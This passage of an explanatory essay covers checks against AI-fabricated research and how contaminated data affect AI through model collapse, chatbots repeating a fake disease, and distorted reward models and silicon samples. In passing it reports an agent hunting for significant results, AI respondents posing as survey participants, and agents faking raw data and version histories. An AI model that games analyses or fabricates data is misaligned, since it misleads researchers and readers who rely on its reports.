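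These rules did not keep the numbers down. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600. Submissions to two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, had risen by only 50% and 66%. STOC might have received more without the rules, but a limit of five submissions per author affects very few people, since 333 authors writing alone could have produced the whole list.

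The video is the more promising idea, because AI doesn't shorten the time a person needs to give a talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20-to-30-minute video with the author visible and forbid AI-generated presentations. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on a polished video for an earlier conference, though a plain recording is enough under the new rules.

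In mathematics, a video talk can show that an author understands a theorem, and anyone can check the proof in the paper. In psychology, the evidence is participants' answers, which readers can't verify from the paper alone. Someone who invented the data could still explain it well, so a video would mainly expose careless researchers.

Talks also put some honest authors at a disadvantage. An author who speaks halting English or has a speech disability could have a sound paper rejected, although STOC lets authors ask for exceptions. By contrast, arXiv's new requirement that papers have an English version, reported by Physics Today, is easier to meet now that software translates well. Showing reviewers the authors' names makes conflicts of interest easier to avoid, but it also lets reviewers favor a famous author over a newcomer.

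### Asking for a second sample

Some rules apply only to papers that are especially easy to generate. arXiv's computer science section accepts review articles and position papers only with proof that they were accepted elsewhere, as The Decoder reports. SocArXiv turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, while its moderators wrote a policy, according to Cohen (2026). Both measures save moderators' time, but arXiv's rule leaves other reviewers to judge those papers.

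The publisher Frontiers instead requires authors to add either a new experiment that supports the result or extra data from their own institution. The rule covers papers based only on computer analysis of biological data or public datasets, and those that use Mendelian randomization, a method that uses genetic differences to look for causes of disease. Elena Vicario, Frontiers' head of research integrity, described the rule to MedPage Today in September 2026. According to a Chinese summary, *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻* (康, 2026), Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in the previous year as simple queries of public data. More than 3,000 of them used NHANES, the American health survey behind many formulaic papers.

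These figures show that a publisher can turn away many such papers, but not how many were worthless or how many later appeared elsewhere.

A psychology journal could require that a pattern found in an existing dataset also appear in a new sample. Recruiting 500 people on Connect for a ten-minute study costs about $1,040. If the authors have to use the same analysis, a false pattern has about a 2.5% chance of reappearing in the same direction. A researcher who mass-produced false findings would therefore spend about $42,000 on participants for each finding that passed.

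The rule would also cost honest researchers money. With 500 people, a true correlation of 0.10 would reach significance only about 61% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 780 people and $1,600, which is a lot for a doctoral student and may be out of reach for a scholar without a grant. A fabricator would pay nothing, because they could invent a second dataset as easily as the first. The rule would work much better if the journal could confirm that the new participants existed.

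### Records that authors can't write themselves

Avasthi wants preprint servers to move papers faster if they link their claims to raw data, code and version histories. Honest researchers produce these records anyway, and she argues that faking them convincingly at scale is much harder. A record is hard to fake when someone else keeps it, but her argument is doubtful for files that researchers create themselves. An AI agent can simulate raw answers with plausible time stamps, write the analysis code and build up a version history.

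Participant platforms and survey companies already have most of what such a record would need. It could work in four steps:

1. When a study closes, the survey company computes a hash of the raw data, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single answer. It adds a digital signature that only the company can produce.
2. The platform signs a statement of how many people it paid for that study, when, and how much.
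3. The authors send both records to the journal with the data.
4. The journal checks the signatures and recomputes the hash.

Someone fabricating a study like Explore Science's would then have to recruit and pay real accounts, which would raise the cost from about $114 back to about $4,600. They also couldn't edit the answers afterwards without changing the hash.

The records would still show only that accounts were paid. A fabricator could fill the study with AI respondents told to support the hypothesis, so the signature would be only as reliable as the platform's identity checks. A researcher could also run a study ten times and submit the records of the best attempt. The platform could prevent that by listing the researcher's other studies on the same statement.

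Ethics approvals are weaker evidence. They usually show that a committee accepted a plan, and one approval can cover many experiments, as Auto-Psych's did. A journal can ask the committee whether an approval is genuine, but a genuine approval doesn't establish that a particular study took place.

Signing a file would cost a platform very little. But the scheme would risk excluding researchers who recruit without a platform, for example in schools, clinics or villages. Journals would need another way to check their work, perhaps by asking the school or clinic to confirm it. Researchers backed by a university would find that easier to arrange. The scheme is untested, so there is no evidence of how many fabricators it would deter.

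### Can AI fake a plan?

An author can't backdate a preregistration, because the registry records when it arrived. But the author can collect the data first and then file a plan to look for a result they have already found. They can also file many plans and mention only the successful one. With 20 plans to test effects that don't exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 64% at the usual 5% threshold. A fabricator can file a single plan and invent data to match.

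AI makes all of this cheaper. Producing a question, a literature search and a study plan cost the Explore Science system only $8.60. A payment record from the platform would expose the first trick by showing that participants finished before the author filed the plan, and a public list of the author's registrations would expose the second. Neither would stop someone who fabricates data, so a plan works better when paired with a record of where the data came from.

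Registered Reports go further because the journal accepts the plan before seeing any results. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 standard articles. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the standard articles. Some of that gap may come from what researchers choose to study, since many of the Registered Reports were replications and researchers may prefer the format for ideas they doubt.

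The format fixes the analysis in advance, so it is particularly useful against agents that search for statistically significant results, as GPT-6-Luna did. Because acceptance is guaranteed, a fabricator also gains nothing by inventing a positive result, but could still make up data to avoid paying participants.

The main drawback is delay. Reviewers might take months to approve the plan for a study that a pipeline can run overnight, and a researcher on a one-year contract may not be able to wait. The format could also attract mass-produced plans. A hundred plans from a system like Explore Science's would cost $860, and each would need expert reviewers. A journal that offered the format widely would probably need to limit how many plans each person could have under review.

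### Catching errors after publication

Automated checks work best on clear-cut faults, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a search of about 2.5 million biomedical papers and more than 125 million references. He told 林 (*AI催生生物医学科研危机*, 2026) that the rate of invented references had risen from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. The Next Web reports that one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 contained at least one invented reference.

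False alarms were the hardest problem for Topaz's team. If the software had wrongly flagged one in a thousand genuine references, it would have produced 125,000 false alarms, while the rates Topaz gives imply only a few thousand invented references. The team used a language model for a first pass and had people check its results, reaching 91% accuracy. The study also shows that finding errors isn't enough, since 98.4% of the papers with invented references had been neither corrected nor retracted at the time of the search.

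Penalties could make authors check their own references. Since May 2026, arXiv has banned authors for a year over clear evidence that they didn't check AI output, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover comments. A section chair must confirm each ban, and authors can appeal. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue has to accept their papers before arXiv will, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*. This should make careless researchers read their drafts, but a fabricator can run a reference checker before submitting. 康 reports that people accused of fraud now use AI to write long rebuttals, which take up more of investigators' time.

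Funded replication tests the finding itself. If a journal repeated a random 5% of its online experiments at $1,040 each, the cost would average $52 per published paper. A funder or the publisher would have to cover this, and studies of rare groups or of changes over many years would be hard to include.

Replication is a poor way to identify fabricators, however, because so many honest findings also fail to replicate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 papers are fabricated and all 20 fail, along with half of the other 980. Only about 4% of the 510 failures would be fabrications. Readers would learn which results to trust, but a journal couldn't reasonably punish an author for one failed replication.

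### Hiring people on three papers

None of these checks changes the reward for a long list of publications. Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, argues that medical schools and universities that don't want a literature full of junk should stop encouraging researchers to publish so much, according to 康. The extra submissions that *Organization Science* received from ranking-conscious business schools support his argument.

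Employers could ask applicants for their three best papers and ignore the rest. The German Research Foundation introduced a similar rule for grant applications in 2010, when it limited the publications in a CV to five. A three-paper limit removes the reward for publishing more and helps people whose research is slow. But it doesn't remove the incentive to run many studies and show only the luckiest. Sixty studies of effects that don't exist will produce about three significant results at the 5% threshold, which is enough to fill an application.

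A committee can reduce that risk by reading the three papers closely and questioning the applicant about them, including the studies that didn't work. With 200 applicants, it would have to read 600 papers. Committees without time for that may rely on the reputation of an applicant's university or adviser, which would hurt newcomers and scholars outside well-known institutions.

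## What happens to AI trained on a contaminated literature?

Language models learn from papers in bulk, without anyone questioning the researchers about doubtful studies, and chatbots look up more papers while answering. Bad behavioral evidence can reach an AI system as training text, as a source a chatbot finds in a search, as human data used to train a model directly, or as AI-generated answers used in place of survey responses. Researchers have documented errors from searches and from these AI-generated survey answers, but the case for harm through training is mostly theoretical so far.

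### Papers as training text

A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. If some of that text came from an earlier model, or reports answers that AI respondents gave, the new model learns partly from AI output, which researchers call synthetic data. Repeating this can cause model collapse, a gradual loss of variety and accuracy. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 and described their experiments in Nature in 2024. They trained each version of a small language model on text from the previous version, and by the ninth round a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits.

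A much simpler example shows why. Suppose half of a population agrees with a statement. Researchers survey 100 people, and a model learns only the share who agreed. It then generates 100 answers, a second model learns the share from those, and so on. The table shows how far each model's estimate typically is from the true 50%, in percentage points.

| Model | Learns only from the previous model's answers | Learns from all answers so far, human and synthetic |
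|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Second | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| Tenth | 15.5 | 6.2 |
| Hundredth | 39.8 | 6.4 |

In the middle column, each model adds its own sampling error to the errors of the model before it. A view held by only one of the original 100 people would have about a five in six chance of disappearing within ten rounds of copying, and no later model could recover it.

In the last column, the human answers stay in the data. The newest batch is a tenth of the tenth model's training data, so it adds only a hundredth as much squared error as the original survey had. The total squared error grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, and never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after this limit.

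*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to them prevents collapse rather than just delaying it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches an apparently opposite conclusion, that collapse generally persists when real and synthetic data are mixed, unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. By one standard, the hundredth model in the last column has not collapsed, because its error has almost stopped growing. But its error is 6.4 points, and would have been only 0.5 if all 10,000 answers it learned from had been human. *Strong Model Collapse* compares mixed data with the same amount of real data in this way. *Position* (2025) defends the first standard and points out that the real share of the data can fall towards zero, as synthetic data accumulate, without causing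 collapse.

Fresh human data help too. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives how much weight models must give to the new real data they receive in every round to prevent collapse. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), collapse is inevitable when synthetic data replace real data entirely, but not when even 1% of the data remain real.

Full collapse is unlikely because developers will probably keep some older human text. The more ordinary problem for psychology is that false findings would be mixed in with true ones, and keeping old papers in the training text doesn't help a model identify which new ones are wrong. *Strong Model Collapse* is more relevant to this problem because it counts any data that differ systematically from real data as synthetic. A survey with many careless respondents would also fit that definition. The paper finds that performance generally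 degrades more in larger models when the difference is substantial.

### A made-up disease in chatbot answers

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a bad paper soon after someone posts it. To test how fake research spreads, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, a skin condition supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing your eyes. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*. The authors were fictitious, and Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* notes that the funders included the "University of Fellowship of the Ring".

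Within weeks, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were describing the disease as real, Futurism reports. Other researchers then cited the fake preprints in peer-reviewed articles. The preprint server has since removed the preprints.

Osmanovic Thunström discussed the experiment in the Scientific American podcast *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She wanted to show how information moves through the whole system, including training. The chatbots picked up the material quickly, which suggests that they found it by searching, since developers usually take months to train and release a model. The blog posts may also have influenced the chatbots more than the preprints did.

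The experiment shows that chatbots can repeat obvious fakes, but it doesn't measure how often they do. It was also an easy case for the faker, because no genuine research on bixonimania existed to contradict the fake papers. A fake paper on anchoring would be outnumbered by decades of real studies. The danger is greater for narrow questions, such as whether people who remember colors precisely are better at rotating objects in their minds, where a search might turn up only two or three papers.

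Chatbots also handle retracted papers poorly. In a 2025 study, Thelwall and colleagues asked a small version of ChatGPT to assess 217 articles 30 times each. All the articles had been retracted or had other serious problems, but none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The model was weak by current standards, and the researchers did not have it search the web.

A chatbot could check each source against a list of retractions before using it, which is much easier than removing a claim from a trained model. But the check would catch only papers that publishers have retracted. Richardson and colleagues found that 28.7% of the suspected paper-mill articles they could trace had been retracted, so the check would miss most of them.

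### Training directly on people's choices

Some models are trained directly on participants' answers. The best known is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in Nature in 2025. They further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict what participants would do in psychology experiments. The training data, called Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In nearly all of the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than specialized psychological theories did.

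Psych-101 includes online studies, including a large set of gambling decisions from MTurk published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. AI respondents can't have contaminated those data, though careless people could have. If attentive people pick one of two options 80% of the time and 10% of the sample clicks at random, that option's recorded share will be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. A model trained on the data would predict slightly more erratic choices than attentive people make.

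Future versions of Centaur are more exposed to contamination because psychologists will want to add newer experiments. If some of the new participants are AI agents, Centaur could become better at predicting agents and worse at predicting people. A test on held-out participants from the same studies wouldn't reveal this, since the test group would contain the same share of agents. The developers would need some data from supervised participants to notice it. This problem is plausible, but so far there is no documented case.

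Chatbot developers use human judgments too. In a common method, paid raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and the developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores. If a rater asks another chatbot which answer is better, the reward model learns from that chatbot's choices instead of a person's.

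Suppose people prefer the more flattering of two answers 60% of the time, and an AI prefers it 90% of the time. If AI secretly supplies 30% of the ratings, the flattering answer wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 90% = 69% of comparisons. Reward models commonly convert such percentages into scores as follows:

score difference = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

This contamination raises the difference from 0.41 to 0.80, nearly doubling the reward for flattery. If 30% of raters instead clicked at random, the difference would fall to 0.28.

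Nobody knows how realistic the 30% is. Veselovsky and colleagues' high estimate for MTurk came from a summarizing job, and a chatbot saves much less effort when someone only has to pick an answer. Still, over half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved a choice, a rating or another fixed format, so we can't assume that raters work without AI.

Some developers openly use AI ratings in place of human ones, which can work well if the AI applies a clear written standard. Hidden AI use is worse because the developer pays for human judgment and has no reason to check whether it got any.

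### Surveys without people

A silicon sample replaces human participants with answers from a language model. A researcher describes a person to the model, asks how that person would answer, and repeats this for hundreds of descriptions. In a digital twin, the description is based on information about a real individual.

Pew Research Center tested digital twins against high-quality polls in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that they tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. Readers of such a poll would overestimate both the divisions between groups and the agreement within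 them.

The panel company Verasight published figures from a similar exercise in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*. It asked the twins about President Trump, voting for Congress and, in a new question, housing rules, then compared their answers with those of the people they represented.

| What Verasight compared | Error |
|---|---|
| Overall approval of Trump | About 4 points |
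| Hispanic and Black respondents' opinions, on average | About 15 points |
| Small subgroups, at worst | 30 points |
| People who disapproved of Trump | About 20% wrongly switched to approval |

The error in the first row looks tolerable because individual errors cancel out. If 55% of the real people disapproved of Trump, switching a fifth of them would add 11 points to his approval. For the total to be off by only 4 points, the twins must have moved at least 7 points' worth of people the other way. The 30-point figure is weaker evidence, because estimates for small groups of real people are also noisy.

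Pew's twins tended to exaggerate group differences, but models can also understate them. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys and found that the models shrank group differences on some topics and inflated them on others. The models also rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most.

Overall, Ratto's models predicted each group's answers less accurately than using the survey average for every group. For example, if 60% of men and 50% of women support a policy, a guess of 55% for both is off by 5 points for each. A model that predicts 70% for men and 40% for women is off by 10 points for each, even though it correctly predicts more support among men. The models did worst for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. These are also some of the hardest people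 to reach with ordinary surveys, so researchers might most want a substitute for them.

Experiments don't seem any easier. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, had ten models act as participants in 12 classic studies whose effects other researchers had reliably reproduced. They scored whether the human and AI data supported the same conclusion:

agreement = (chance of an effect in people × chance of an effect in AI) + (chance of no effect in people × chance of no effect in AI)

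If an effect is 95% likely given the human data and 20% likely given the AI data, the agreement is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.23. The team scored effect sizes separately, since an AI sample can show the right effect at ten times its real size.

Agreement between the models' answers and people's was limited and inconsistent. The models' answers often clustered at two extremes, while people's formed a single peak, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers described the participants. Larger models did not reliably do better. Studies this famous were probably in the models' training text, so the models would likely do worse on a new experiment.

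Elections test synthetic data on results that no model can have memorized. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data with same-day polling averages in 14 races. The synthetic data missed the gap between the two main candidates by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the polling averages. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. The synthetic data did respectably for a method that contacted no voters, especially since a polling average is harder to beat than a single poll. But the test was small, and Verasight sells access to human respondents.

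Even if a silicon sample predicted answers well, it wouldn't be a survey. *AI polls are fake polls* argues that polls exist to collect new information. Companies that sell silicon samples respond partly by feeding their systems more data. Ben Warner, a cofounder of Electric Twin, describes the task as using what is known about, say, 5,000 people to predict how they would answer another question. This is reasonable if the client knows it is buying a prediction. But if someone publishes the prediction as public opinion, readers may mistake it for evidence about people, and later models may be trained on it as if it were.

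### Does each round make the next one worse?

These routes could form a loop. AI supplies some of the answers in a study, the study reports a distorted effect, and a model that learns from the paper then gives more distorted answers in the next study.

The mixture formula shows how much such a loop could add. Westwood's agent exaggerated a 9-point human effect by 25 points. Suppose that each new model fully believes the latest published effect and again exaggerates it by 25 points. If c is the contaminated share of the sample, the published effect settles at:

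long-run effect = human effect + 25 × c / (1 − c)

| Contaminated share | Human effect | Published effect after one round | Published effect in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 points | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 9 points | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 9 points | 19.0 | 25.7 |

When AI supplies 1% or 10% of the answers, nearly all the damage happens in the first round. Human participants correct the estimate in each round, much as retained human data do in the model-collapse example. The loop becomes serious only when AI supplies a large share of the answers, and a literature built on silicon samples would have no human participants to correct it. Even the 10% row is pessimistic, because a real model would not replace everything it knew with the latest paper.

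Researchers have evidence for some links in this loop but have not followed one finding all the way around it.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI answers enter human studies | Measured, at about 1% of ordinary submissions on Prolific and more in writing tasks |
| They change the results | Measured in a few surveys, where removing suspect answers moved percentages by up to 6 points |
| Chatbots repeat false papers | Documented for bixonimania, with no general rate |
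| False findings in training text distort a later model's answers to studies | Conjecture |

The last link probably doesn't matter much at present. Behavioral papers are a tiny part of a model's training data. Even 100,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) would total a billion tokens, less than 0.01% of the roughly 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3.1. Models also learn about people from novels, news and conversations, which mass-produced psychology papers don't change.

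Developers can also filter their training text by removing duplicates and low-quality pages or giving extra weight to trusted sources. Filters work less well on contaminated studies than on AI-written spam. A careful psychologist may write a paper herself without knowing that some of her participants were software, and her prose would show no sign of this.

The older literature will also remain available, and AI respondents cannot have corrupted a study from 2010. This makes it a useful baseline but an unreliable one, since about half of the papers from 2009 to 2018 that Tyner and colleagues tested failed to replicate. A model trained only on old papers would avoid AI contamination but still learn many false findings.

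Old data also can't show what people think about anything new, including AI. Developers and researchers will keep needing fresh answers from people, preferably from sources that are hard to flood with AI-generated responses. For example, Pew Research Center says each member of its probability panel has a single account and takes fewer than two surveys a month on average.
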